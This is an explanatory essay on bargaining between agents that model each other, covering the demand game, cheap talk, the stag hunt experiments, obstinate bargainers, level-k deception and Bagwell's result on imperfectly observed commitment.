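# Predicted and signalled choices in bargaining between agents that model each other

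## What is the difference between predicting a choice and signalling one?

Bargaining is how parties who would all gain from an agreement settle which agreement to make, as when a buyer and a seller negotiate the price of a house, or a union and an employer negotiate wages. Part of bargaining is finding terms that suit everyone. The rest is a contest over shares, in which more for one side means less for the other. Schelling (1980) observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* that each party in this contest is guided mainly by what it expects the other to accept. Each side therefore tries to predict the other's choice. It also signals its own, by naming a final price or getting up to leave, to shape what the other predicts. These are different acts, but a party can easily do both in one sentence.

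### The demand game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, models the contest over shares with a simple game. Two players, A and B, have $10 to divide. Each demands a share without seeing the other's demand. If the demands total $10 or less, each player gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. Suppose A demands $6. If B demands $4, both get their shares. If B demands $5, the total is $11 and both get nothing, although B would have preferred $4 to nothing.

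A player's best response is the action that pays it most, given what it expects the other to do. If A expects B to demand 4, A's best response is 6, since 5 would waste a dollar and 7 would lose everything. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, each a best response to the others. In the demand game every split that sums to exactly 10 is an equilibrium. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lecture slides, gives the argument for the general version of the game, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1953. Start from any such split. A player who asks for less gets less, with nothing in return. A player who asks for more pushes the total over the limit and gets nothing. In whole dollars that makes eleven equilibria, from 10 and 0 to 0 and 10. (There is also a perverse one in which both players demand 10. Neither can do better by changing, because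 the other's demand leaves nothing to win.)

A player can therefore know the rules, know that the other player is rational, and still not know what to ask for. Crawford calls this a coordination problem in which the outcome depends mainly on the players' beliefs.

Crawford argues that a model in which both sides name a single demand at the same instant can also represent haggling. When bargainers lose little by delaying before a deadline, the only part of each one's strategy that matters is the lowest share it can be brought to accept by the end. Those two lowest shares then work just like two simultaneous demands.

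The problem shows up in experiments that Al Roth and collaborators ran in the late 1970s and early 1980s, in which pairs of people had to divide 100 lottery tickets before a deadline. The tickets gave each person a chance at their own prize, typically $5 for one and $20 for the other. They could send each other almost any message. When subjects knew only their own prize, nearly all pairs split the tickets 50-50. When both knew both prizes, the $5 subject often asked for more than half and got it. Agreements then averaged about halfway between an even split and the division that would equalise expected winnings, which gives 80 tickets to the $5 subject and 20 to the other. Between 8% and 33% of negotiations, depending on the conditions, ended without agreement. Failure was most common when the subjects knew enough to appeal to more than one standard of fairness, or when they could not be sure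 what the other knew.

The $10 game can produce waste on that scale without anyone making a mistake. Suppose each player demands either 3 or 7 and chooses at random, with probability 4/7 of demanding 7. A demand of 3 always earns 3. A demand of 7 succeeds only when the other player demands 3, so it earns 7 × 3/7 = 3 on average. No other demand does better, so this too is an equilibrium. Both players demand 7, and get nothing, in 16 rounds out of 49, or about 33%. Roth proposed an explanation of this type. Its predictions came close to the disagreement rates in these experiments but, by Crawford's account, fit a later, more comprehensive experiment less well.

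### Mutual modelling

A's best demand depends on B's, and B's on A's, so each has to ask what the other expects. In this mutual modelling, each agent forms its expectation of the other partly from what it thinks the other expects of it. Schelling imagines a bargainer about to concede who thinks, "He won't because he thinks I will." The other bargainer thinks so because of what he takes the first to think, and so on. Misyak and Chater (2014) similarly note in *Virtual bargaining* that each agent may wonder how the others could infer what it will do when it does not yet know that itself, and that all of them could stay lost in thought forever.

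In the demand game, the regress quickly returns to the initial guess. If A guesses that B will demand 7, A's best response is to demand 3. If B foresees this, its best response is to demand 7, as A first guessed. If A had instead guessed 4, the same steps would have led to 6 and back to 4. Adding more levels of reasoning repeats the cycle without giving a player any reason to choose one initial guess over another.

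The starting point has to come from outside this reasoning. Schelling suggests that expectations settle on outcomes that stand out, such as an even split, or a river when two armies need a line to stop at. Misyak and Chater suggest instead that people choose what they would agree to if they could bargain openly. Both ideas lead to 5 and 5 here, so it is sensible for A to expect 5 from B when A has no other information.

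An expectation can therefore also cause the choice it predicts. If A comes to expect B to demand 7, and B knows this, B should demand 7. B can gain money by changing what A expects, which gives B a reason to signal.

### Predicted, signalled and actual actions

In one round of the game, agent B has a predicted, a signalled and an actual action. The predicted action, p, is the demand A expects B to make, given A's evidence. A real prediction would often be a spread of probabilities, but a single number is enough here. The signalled action, m, is the demand B conveys, by words or conduct, that it will make. The actual action, a, is the demand B makes. The prediction is in A's mind, while B produces the signal and the action. A usually treats the signal as evidence, so m can affect p, but A may also know how B has played before or how badly B needs the money. A also has a predicted, a signalled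 and an actual action, because B is predicting A at the same time.

Accuracy means that A foresaw what B did (p = a). Honesty means that B did what it signalled (m = a). Belief in the signal means that A expected what B signalled (p = m). If any two of these hold, so does the third, because all three numbers are then equal, but any one can hold alone. In the table, A always makes its best response to p.

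| What happens | p | m | a | What holds | A demands | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B says 5, means it, and A believes it | 5 | 5 | 5 | all three | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B bluffs and A sees through it | 5 | 7 | 5 | accuracy only | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B means it and A takes it for a bluff | 5 | 7 | 7 | honesty only | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A believes B, who then loses its nerve | 7 | 7 | 5 | belief only | 3 | 3 | 5 |
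| B says 7 and settles on 6, while A expects 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | none | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs depend only on p and a. B's signal earns B nothing unless it changes what A expects or what B does. In the second row, B's signal is false, but neither player loses money as a result. In the third, B does exactly what it signalled, yet both players get nothing, because A had good reason to expect an even split and no reason to take B's signal seriously.

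The fourth row is a little strange because once A believes B's bluff that it will demand 7, B does best to actually demand 7. Whether this gives A any reason to believe the bluff is a separate question about when announcements are informative.

### Intending and predicting one's own conduct

So far A has predicted and B has signalled, which makes the two acts easy to distinguish. They are harder to distinguish when B talks about itself. "I am going to demand 7" could be B's forecast of its own behaviour or an expression of what B has decided to do, and the grammar is the same either way.

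Anscombe (1957) opened *Intention* with this problem, and distinguished predictions from expressions of intention by the justification a speaker would give. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, works through the example of a student who says "I am going to fail this exam." When asked why, the student may answer that every earlier exam in the class went the same way, which is evidence and makes the remark a prediction. But if the student answers that failing will annoy the parents, the remark expressed an intention, because the answer gives what the student finds attractive about failing rather than evidence that it will happen. Speaks also notes that "Because I always do what I want" is an awkward answer, since it looks like evidence but supports the claim only if the student already intends to fail.

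The contrast relies on the idea of a reason for acting, which itself needs explaining, so Anscombe spends much of her book identifying the sense of "Why?" that asks for such a reason. In the wording of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, her final test is that a first-person statement about one's future action expresses an intention, and is more than a mere prediction, if that "Why?" applies to it.

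Her best-known illustration is a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. But if the shopper's list says butter and the basket holds margarine, the mistake is in the shopping, and the shopper corrects it by changing what is in the basket. If the detective's list says butter, the detective has to correct the list. A's prediction of B is like the detective's list, and B's intention is like the shopping list. When A expects 7 and B demands 5, A was wrong about B, and B has not failed at anything.

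A signal can differ from the intention behind it, because B can signal that it will demand 7 while intending to demand 5. B says 7 to get A to ask for only 3, and has a different reason for demanding 5. Anscombe distinguishes two ways in which a statement of intention can turn out false: the speaker was lying, or the speaker meant it and did not carry it out. Checking whether m = a does not distinguish them. A bargainer who sincerely says 7 and then backs down fails the check, as a liar does, and a liar who changes its mind may pass. "Honesty" in this sense means that the signal matches the conduct, which an observer can check afterwards more easily than sincerity.

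*Prediction and Decision*, a 2026 draft paper by the philosopher Hieronymi for the Aristotelian Society, distinguishes predicting from deciding by the question a person is settling. You might predict that you will lose a match, or you might decide to throw it, and either way you expect to lose. Anyone can use evidence to consider whether you will lose, but only you can settle whether to lose, based on the reasons for and against losing. Neither question can replace the other. If neuroscientists with a chip in your brain assure you that you will go for a walk at lunchtime, you may be quite sure that you will, but you still have to decide to go if you are to walk intentionally.

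Hieronymi mainly argues against a further idea, with roots in Kant, that predicting and deciding belong to separate standpoints, so that someone making a decision must set aside predictions about it. In her counterexamples, the prediction and the decision agree. Suppose a friend who knows you well is certain that you will adopt a child. You trust the friend, so you are certain too, but you have not decided, because you do not yet see the reasons the way the friend expects you to. Your certainty does not stop you from deciding. For you to decide, the future has to depend on your decision, but it does not have to be uncertain. A prediction can even be a reason for a decision, as when someone who expects to lose a match throws it to save strength.

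This weakens the puzzle that Misyak and Chater describe, because other people can know what an agent will do before the agent has decided if they know which reasons the agent will find convincing. But the puzzle remains in the demand game. The friend can foresee the adoption because the reasons for adopting do not depend on what the friend predicts. B's reason for demanding 7, however, is that A will demand 3, and A will demand 3 only if A predicts that B will demand 7. To predict B's demand, A would therefore already need to know its own prediction.

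### "I expect you to accept 3"

Suppose A and B are dividing 10, and before they name their demands, A tells B that it expects B to ask for 3. A has stated a prediction about B's demand and also signalled that it will demand 7 itself, because a player who expects the other to ask for 3 has no reason to ask for anything else.

Asking A for its justification separates prediction from signalling less cleanly here than in the exam example. A might say that people in B's position usually take 3, which is ordinary evidence. Or A might say that it is going to demand 7, so 3 is the best B can do. This second answer states an intention, but it is also good evidence about what B will do, as long as B believes it. If B believes it and asks for 3, the prediction comes true, even if A had no grounds for it before speaking.

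Schelling describes a buyer who would pay up to 20 for something, and a seller who knows this. The buyer claims to be firmly resolved not to go above 16, and the seller gives in. It is hard to say whether the buyer fooled the seller, convinced the seller of the truth, or simply didn't know what would come next if the tactic failed. Schelling concludes that "bluffing" and "fooling" are not adequate words for it. In the terms above, the buyer signalled 16 and paid 16, so signal and action match. But the signal was really about what the buyer would do if the seller refused, and the seller didn't refuse. Judging the honesty of such a signal requires comparing it with what the agent would have done, which nobody gets to observe when the signal works.

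Conduct also blurs the line between predicting and signalling, because each bargainer knows that the other is watching. Schelling grants that manoeuvres may be ambiguous or deliberately deceptive, but holds that they have an "evidential quality that mere speech has not." If B walks to the door, A has some evidence that B is ready to leave. If B did it so that A would see, B has also sent a signal, but A may be unable to tell whether B intended one.

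### Warnings and threats

The everyday words "threat" and "warning" mark a closely related difference, as Schelling uses them. Someone makes a threat when they say they will respond to an event in a way they would plainly prefer not to once it had happened. They give a warning when they would have an incentive to respond that way anyway. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, because you would want to call them, whereas saying that you will shoot is normally a threat. Schelling points out that nobody will believe a person who threatens to blow up everyone in the room if the window stays open, unless that person has somehow left themselves no choice.

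The same statement can be a prediction or a signal. In a version of the demand game, A names its share first and B answers after seeing it. Beforehand, B says, "Ask for more than 3 and we both get nothing." If B will still be free to choose after A's demand, this is a threat, since B's best answer to a demand of 5 is 5, and carrying out the threat would cost B that 5. If B has already handed a referee a sealed demand for 7 that it cannot withdraw, B is only warning A of a fact. Schelling notes in a footnote that when the commitment comes first, it changes the speaker's incentives, and telling the other side about it afterwards is in effect a warning.

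American labour law has to draw this kind of line, because an employer may tell workers what it thinks a union would lead to but may not threaten them over it. The NLRB's *Board Restores Prior Standard Governing Employer Statements about Unionization’s Impact*, a notice from the federal agency that rules on such disputes, sets out the test the Supreme Court laid down in 1969. A lawful prediction of bad effects must rest on objective fact and concern probable consequences beyond the employer's control. If the bad effects would come from the employer's own actions, the statement is a threat of retaliation. In a 2024 case involving Starbucks, the agency extended this test to statements about how a union would change relations between individual employees and their employer. It had previously treated most of those statements as lawful regardless of their basis, under a rule from 1985.

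Schelling and the Court divide the cases differently. Suppose an employer says that informal shift swaps will end if the union wins, and that it would have its own reasons for ending them. Schelling would call the statement a warning, because the employer would want to end the swaps anyway. By the agency's wording it is a threat, because the employer would be the one ending them. The distinction between p and m agrees with the Court here, because a statement about the speaker's own choice is a signal, however easy that choice may be to predict. A warning in Schelling's sense is then a signal that the listener could have worked out alone by knowing the speaker's incentives, so the listener can believe it without trusting the speaker. With a threat, those incentives would lead the listener to predict a different action from the one announced, so the speaker needs something besides the announcement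 to make it credible.

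## When does announcing one's own choice tell the other side anything?

A non-binding announcement can still be credible if the listener can see that the speaker has no reason to lie. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, binds no one and cannot be checked. "I will demand 7" is cheap talk unless B has committed itself to that demand. Cheap talk can still affect payoffs through the listener's response, and the speaker may also lose if the listener draws the wrong conclusion. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, therefore call it a verbal confusion to think that such talk is worthless.

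A listener can always rationally ignore cheap talk. If A ignores what B says, B may as well speak at random, and if B speaks at random, A is right to ignore it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people who share a language behave this way. They think a listener starts from the usual meaning of the words and then asks why the speaker would want to be believed.

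### Two tests of credibility

In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together in a town with three equally good restaurants. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." She wants Roberto to believe her if she is really going there, but not if she is going somewhere else, because then she would eat alone. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

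Roberto can also ask what Susan will want to do once she thinks he believes her. She will expect to find him at Eatery 2, so she will want to go there. A message is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. Equivalently, the announced action and the listener's best response to it form an equilibrium.

An announcement of what the speaker will do is self-committing if following through is the speaker's best choice whenever the listener expects it. It is self-signalling if a speaker who plans to do something else would not want the listener to expect the announced action. Susan's message meets both conditions, and Farrell and Rabin expect Roberto to believe it.

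A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma is not credible on its own. Suppose Susan and Roberto are working on a joint project. Each does better with low effort whatever the other does, but they would both rather both work hard than both put in low effort. If Susan says she will work hard, she wants Roberto to believe her whatever she plans to do, and she has no reason to follow through if he believes her.

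### Aumann's stag hunt

In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann found a case where the tests give different results. Farrell and Rabin tell it as a story about two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, who each decide whether to hunt stag or rabbits. Catching a stag takes both of them. The table gives Artemis's payoff first.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
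|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis says that she plans to hunt stag. This announcement is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 from joining her and only 8 from hunting rabbits. But even if Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to believe the announcement, because she gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and 7 if Calliope also hunts rabbits. Artemis would therefore make the same announcement whatever she intended. Aumann concluded that even an agreement between the two to hunt stag conveys no information about what they will do.

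Calliope also needs to be very confident that Artemis will hunt stag before she does so herself. If Artemis hunts stag with probability q, Calliope earns 9q on average from stag and 8q + 7(1 − q) = 7 + q from rabbits, so stag is better only if q is above 7/8.

Farrell and Rabin took Aumann's argument seriously but suspected that talk would often lead both players to hunt stag anyway. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with 252 people in Barcelona, mostly students. Each session had ten periods, and players were randomly re-matched for each one. In the main condition, one player in each pair marked on a slip of paper which action they intended to play. The other player read it, and then both chose. The three versions of the game differed in how much a lone stag hunter lost, and the riskiest used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten.

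In some other sessions, nobody sent messages. In the rest, senders had to choose their action before writing the message, and receivers knew this. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to check whether senders simply felt bound by their messages.

| Condition | Senders who announced the cooperative action | Pairs in which both took it |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no messages | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message then action | 95% | 86% |
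| Stag hunt, action then message | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message then action | 79% | 2% |

Messages clearly helped when people sent them before acting. Senders in the prisoner's dilemma kept only 7 of their 71 promises to cooperate, so the messages did not work by making people feel bound. The 38% is an average over the six groups that acted first, which differed widely. Two hunted stag almost throughout, two quickly settled on rabbits, and two were still mixed after ten periods. In a cautious test that counts each group as one observation, Charness could not distinguish these six groups' results from those without messages.

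Joseph Farrell had anticipated this difference in 1988. He found Aumann's objection compelling if the sender chooses an action before a message, but less clear if the message comes first. Charness sees no obvious theoretical reason for the order to matter. A plausible explanation is that being believed gives the sender a reason to hunt stag only while the choice is still open. Once the sender has chosen, the receiver can only ask whether a sender who chose rabbits would have sent the same message. Senders who had already chosen rabbits announced stag in 63 of 95 cases. Announcements of stag were true 57% of the time when the action came first and 94% of the time when the message came first.

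The results of an earlier experiment were closer to Aumann's view. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had people at the University of Manchester announce their intentions to each other simultaneously by computer. In one game, the safe action paid 800 points whatever the other player did, so someone who meant to play safe had nothing to gain by lying. When both players announced the risky action, both took it in 137 of 148 cases (93%). A second game had Aumann's payoff structure. People announced the risky action about as often, but when both announced it, both took it in only 32 of 130 cases (25%). Talk still helped a little, raising the share of all pairs that reached the best outcome from 5.5% to 18.5%.

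Charness reran this second game with written messages from only one player, and 84% of pairs reached the best outcome. So the payoffs alone cannot explain the difference between Barcelona and Manchester. The two-way messages, the computers or the people could have caused it, but Charness could not establish which.

Both results make sense if either belief or disbelief in such announcements can sustain itself. In the Barcelona version with Aumann's payoffs, senders kept 79 of 89 announcements of stag (89%), just above the 7/8 needed to make believing them worthwhile. In Manchester, people who had agreed on the risky action took it only about half the time, so their partners earned more by ignoring the agreement. Aumann's argument shows that the payoffs give a listener no reason to believe the announcement, but whether belief is a mistake depends on how often speakers in that population do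 what they announce.

Announcements could also be informative if people find it unpleasant to break their word, and experiments on promises suggest that many do. Heller and Sturrock (2020), in *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, model two partners who each promise a level of effort and then choose one. Each wants to work a little less than the other. If lying carries no penalty, both end up doing no work, whatever they promised. The model then adds a psychological penalty that grows with the square of the gap between promise and effort. When this penalty is moderate for both partners, they promise effort and provide it. When it is very high, effort falls back to zero, because each partner knows that the other must stay close to its promise, so they undercut each other's promises instead.

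### Announcing a high demand

In the demand game, B's announcement "I will demand 7" is self-committing, because B does best to demand 7 once A believes it. Announcements of 5 and 6 are also self-committing, so self-commitment gives A no reason to take any one of the three more seriously than the others.

To apply the self-signalling test, suppose that B has settled on a demand of d and that A, expecting B to demand p, makes its best response of 10 − p. B gets d if p is at least d. If p is lower, the two demands add up to more than $10 and B gets nothing.

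| | A expects 3 and demands 7 | A expects 5 and demands 5 | A expects 7 and demands 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B intends 3 | B gets 3 | B gets 3 | B gets 3 |
| B intends 5 | B gets 0 | B gets 5 | B gets 5 |
| B intends 7 | B gets 0 | B gets 0 | B gets 7 |

Whatever B intends to demand, it never loses and sometimes gains if A expects it to demand more. If B plans to demand 5, it still wants A to expect 7, because that protects it against A demanding 6. Announcing 7 is therefore not self-signalling. Similarly, in another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a job applicant wants the difficult job whether or not she has the ability for it. The employer learns nothing from her claim to have high ability, because she would make it either way.

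If B announces that it will demand 7, A can believe that B will demand at most 7, and that a demand of 3 is safe. If B intended to demand 8, it would not want A to expect 7, because A would then demand 3 and B would get nothing. A cannot tell from the announcement whether B would settle for less, which is what A wants to know. An announcement of 3 would be more informative, since it would rule out every higher demand, but it would also encourage A to demand 7.

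A does not need to be very sure that B will hold firm before giving in. Suppose A thinks B will demand either 5 or 7. If A demands 3, it gets 3 for certain. If A demands 5, it gets 5 if B also demands 5 and nothing if B demands 7. A should therefore give in and demand 3 if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that B will demand 7.

B needs more confidence to carry out its announcement. If B thinks A will demand either $3 or $5, then demanding $5 always succeeds, while demanding $7 succeeds only if A demands $3. B should demand $7 only if it thinks the chance that A will demand $3 is above 5/7, or about 71%. If each side thinks the other is equally likely to make either demand, A demands $3 and B demands $5, leaving $2 unclaimed.

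Bargaining also differs from the stag hunt, where Calliope gets 9, her best outcome, if she believes Artemis's announcement and Artemis keeps to it. When A believes that B will demand 7, A gets 3 instead of the 5 it would get from an even split. A would rather B thought that B's announcements had no effect, and A can make announcements too.

If both say 7, each announcement is self-committing, but they cannot both come true. Farrell and Rabin compare such clashes to two people who meet on a pavement and keep stepping to the same side. When people only want to coordinate, they can solve the problem by talking longer. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. He concluded that talk can achieve some coordination, but not complete coordination if there is even a small conflict of interest, and he extended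 this conclusion to bargaining in which both sides know each other's payoffs.

Farrell and Rabin report that, with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least what it would get in the other's favourite equilibrium of the underlying game. This holds in every plausible equilibrium, because a player can always give up and say, "You choose." In the demand game that minimum is zero, since the other's favourite equilibrium leaves the player with nothing.

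### Imitating obstinate bargainers

High demands would be more informative if some bargainers really did refuse to take less and only they made such demands. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul showed in 2000 why other bargainers make them too. Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, set out the argument for two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie and who lose from delay. Each player may be obstinate, demanding a fixed large share and rejecting anything smaller. Neither can tell directly whether the other is obstinate.

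Some flexible players must imitate obstinate ones by making the same demand. If none did, anyone who made that demand would have to be obstinate, and a flexible opponent would do best to give in at once. A flexible player could then get the large share just by asking for it. Because some flexible players do imitate obstinate ones, their opponents cannot be sure whom they face and sometimes hold out. Two flexible players may both pretend to be obstinate, each waiting for the other to concede while the delay reduces what they have to divide.

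Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel showed in 2002 that an outside option can remove a flexible player's reason to pretend to be obstinate. If the other player can get more by walking away than an obstinate player offers, it will never accept that offer, so the pretence only drives it away.

Heggedal and colleagues tested this with 392 people in Oslo and Copenhagen. In some sessions, the subjects knew they had a 25% chance of facing a robot that always demanded 70% of the pie. The pie shrank by 10% each round. Two players who knew each other to be flexible should have agreed to give the first proposer about 53%. Some sessions also let players leave with a third of the pie, slightly more than the 30% a robot offered.

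With robots but no outside option, 45% of people's opening demands matched the robots' demand of 70%. With the outside option, only 13% did. Heggedal and colleagues estimate that 10% to 13% of the subjects were obstinate and that another 33% to 36% imitated the robots when doing so could benefit them. The first estimate is rough. In sessions without robots or outside options, only half of those who opened by demanding more than two thirds did so again on their next turn.

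Opening with a demand for 70% was also more informative when the outside option was available. An opponent who did so was a robot about 43% of the time without the option (0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.45)) and about 72% with it. The robots behaved the same way in both cases, but the option gave people less reason to copy them.

In sessions without robots, about one opening demand in ten was for more than two thirds of the pie, whether or not players could leave. Heggedal and colleagues suggest that these players had no shared idea of what an obstinate player would demand, and so no obvious demand to copy. Outside options also did not raise total earnings. Deals came sooner, but players walked away more often than the theory predicts, sometimes from offers worth more to them than the outside option.

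### Deceiving listeners who reason only a few steps

If everyone reasoned as these models assume, lies about intentions would never fool an enemy. Crawford (2019) explains why in *Deceived while Rational?*. When two players' interests are opposed, any information in a message helps the listener and so hurts the speaker. The speaker would do better to send an uninformative message, and in equilibrium the listener ignores it. Yet before D-Day, the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais. The Germans put too much of their defence at Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy.

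Equilibrium requires players to choose sensibly given their beliefs, and it also requires their beliefs about each other to be correct. Crawford traces the failure to the second requirement. In his 2003 model, some players instead reason a fixed number of steps from a message's literal meaning. The simplest listener believes the message, one who expects a lie believes the opposite, and one who expects a double bluff returns to the literal meaning. Other players, whom Crawford calls sophisticated, know how common these ways of thinking are and choose their best response.

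Suppose that 60% of listeners believe a message and 40% believe the opposite. A general who announces one target and attacks the other surprises 60% of them, while one who announces the true target surprises only 40%. If the percentages were reversed, announcing the true target would surprise more listeners. Crawford finds an example of a truthful message that deceives in the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. Cao Cao, a defeated general, can escape by an easy main road or by the terrible Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, waits on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao assumes the fires are a trick, takes that road and walks into the ambush.

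Kongming's signal matched his action (m = a), so it counts as honest in that sense, although he sent it to mislead. The Allies' signal was false, and it succeeded because the Germans took it at face value or, as Crawford allows, reversed its meaning one time too many. Whether a speaker sends a true message therefore depends partly on how the speaker expects the listener to interpret it. It makes sense for a bargainer to bluff about its limit to people who believe such claims, while a frank statement may mislead someone who always expects a bluff.

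Top, de Weerd and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game*, looked for these steps of reasoning in a game called Mod-Signal. Two players see the numbers 1 to 24 in a circle. One signals a number, then both choose a number at the same time. A player scores a point by choosing the number one place clockwise of the other player's. The players take turns signalling for 20 rounds.

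Within a single round, the signal is neither self-committing nor self-signalling. If the signaller says 9 and the receiver believes it, the receiver chooses 10, and the signaller would then score by choosing 11. A signaller who honestly chooses 9 gives the receiver the point. But over many rounds, honest players can take turns giving each other a point, so that someone scores every round.

The 21 students in the experiment rarely cooperated. Each played two blocks of rounds against other students and one against a computer program, without being told which was which. Signallers chose the number they had signalled in 26% of rounds against other students and 30% against the program. On a scale where full cooperation scores 1 and random choice scores about 0.04, the students scored 0.15. In every block between two students, someone broke the cooperative pattern within the first three rounds.

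The students may have had little reason to cooperate. They received 10 euros however many points they scored, and 18 of the 21 described the game in terms of winning, losing or opponents. With so few subjects and no money depending on their scores, the result is weak evidence about how often people lie when honesty would pay them. It is better evidence that signals can be informative even when most of them are false. A signaller choosing at random would have matched the signal only about 4% of the time. The false choices also clustered two places ahead of the signal, which is where a signaller would choose if it expected the receiver to believe the signal. A smaller cluster was four places ahead, where a signaller would choose if it expected the receiver to anticipate the choice two places ahead.

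## What happens when the listener relies on its prediction instead of what it observes?

A listener that is certain of its prediction can disregard evidence of what the speaker has already done. A listener may doubt an announcement because the speaker could be lying or could still change its mind, but neither reason applies when the listener has evidence of a move the speaker cannot take back. Suppose B has already handed in a sealed demand for $7, and a clerk who is right 99 times in 100 tells A the amount. If A was certain beforehand that B would demand $5, A will assume the clerk is wrong and demand $5 as planned, and both will get nothing. B's signal matched its action (m = a = 7), but A still predicted 5.

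Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that this kind of certainty can remove the whole benefit of moving first. The usual argument for committing early assumes that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. Bagwell still had one player move first, but let the other see the move only imperfectly.

### A 1% chance of error

In Bagwell's example, a leader and a follower each choose S or C. The letters stand for Stackelberg's model, in which firms choose in turn, and Cournot's, in which they choose at the same time. The payoffs below, with the leader's first, come from *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016), a tutorial that works through the example by computer.

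| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower does best by matching the leader's choice. The leader does better with C whatever the follower does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the follower plays C and 6 instead of 5 if it doesn't. So if they choose at the same time, the leader plays C, the follower foresees this and also plays C, and each gets 4.

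If the leader goes first and the follower sees the move perfectly, the follower answers S with S and C with C. The leader is then choosing between payoffs of 5 and 4, so it plays S. Moving first raises the leader's payoff by 1 and lowers the follower's by 2.

Now suppose the follower sees a signal, s or c, that matches the leader's move 99% of the time. Suppose also that both players use pure strategies, so neither chooses at random. In equilibrium the follower's expectation is correct, so it is certain of the leader's move before it sees the signal.

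If the follower is certain that the leader will play S, it plays S whether it sees s or c, because it takes c to be an observation error. But if the follower always plays S, the leader does better by playing C, which gets it 6. The follower's expectation would then be wrong, so this is not an equilibrium.

If the follower expects C, it likewise treats s as an error and always plays C. The leader then gets 4 from C and 3 from S, so it plays C, as the follower expected. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, and each player gets 4, as if they had moved at the same time.

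Making the observation more accurate does not help. If the follower gives S a probability of x before looking, then after seeing s it should give S a probability of 0.99x / (0.99x + 0.01(1 − x)). When x is 0, this probability is also 0, and would be even if the signal were wrong only once in a million times. Bagwell shows more generally that a game with any such noise has the same pure equilibria as the game with simultaneous moves, as long as the follower has a single best response to each move.

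Nobody makes a mistake in this equilibrium, because the follower predicts C and the leader plays C. But the leader cannot change the prediction by playing S. The follower would see s 99 times out of 100 and dismiss it every time.

The same reasoning applies to the demand game. If B moved first and A saw its demand perfectly, B could demand 9 and A would take the remaining dollar. But if A might mistake any demand for any other, an even split is again an equilibrium, in which A demands 5 whatever it sees. Every other split that was an equilibrium with simultaneous demands is also an equilibrium again, so B's early move no longer determines the split.

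### Keeping the follower in doubt

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, pointing out that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. They showed that when the noise is small, his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the equilibrium with perfect observation.

When observations are 99% accurate, the leader plays S 99% of the time and C 1% of the time. A follower who sees s is almost sure that the leader played S, and plays S. If the follower sees c, either the leader played S and the observation was wrong (0.99 × 0.01), or the leader played C and the observation was right (0.01 × 0.99). These are equally likely, so the follower is indifferent between S and C, and it plays S about 49% of the time.

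This makes the leader indifferent too. The follower answers with S about 99.5% of the time if the leader plays S and about 49.5% of the time if it plays C, so the leader gets 4.99 on average either way. The leader therefore keeps 99% of the advantage it had with perfect observation.

If the observation is wrong with probability e, the leader plays S with probability 1 − e, and a follower who sees c plays S with probability (1 − 4e) / (2 − 4e). With 90% accuracy, the leader still gets about 4.88. Turocy calculates that this equilibrium exists as long as the accuracy is at least 75%. Below that, the follower's response depends too little on the leader's actual choice for S to be worthwhile for the leader.

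In a third equilibrium, the leader plays S only 1% of the time and gets about 4.01, so equilibrium reasoning alone doesn't show whether moving first is an advantage. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory for selecting among equilibria, which picks the one where the leader gets 4.99. That equilibrium is a little odd as a description of behaviour, because a leader who is indifferent between S and C has no reason of its own to play S exactly 99% of the time. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the reply to games with several leaders and followers. Except in special cases, adding a little noise to the observation leaves at least one of the outcomes possible under perfect observation almost unchanged.

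### How much doubt is enough?

The follower could also be uncertain because it doesn't know the leader well. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that Bagwell's result holds only if the follower is completely certain about the leader's behaviour, which is rare outside theory.

Even slight doubt about a prediction can let an observation change the listener's mind. In Bagwell's example, a follower who expects C but gives S more than a 1% chance will think S more likely than C after seeing s. In the demand game, a report of 7 from the clerk raises A's estimate of the chance of 7 above 40%, the level at which A should give in, even if that estimate was only 0.7% beforehand.

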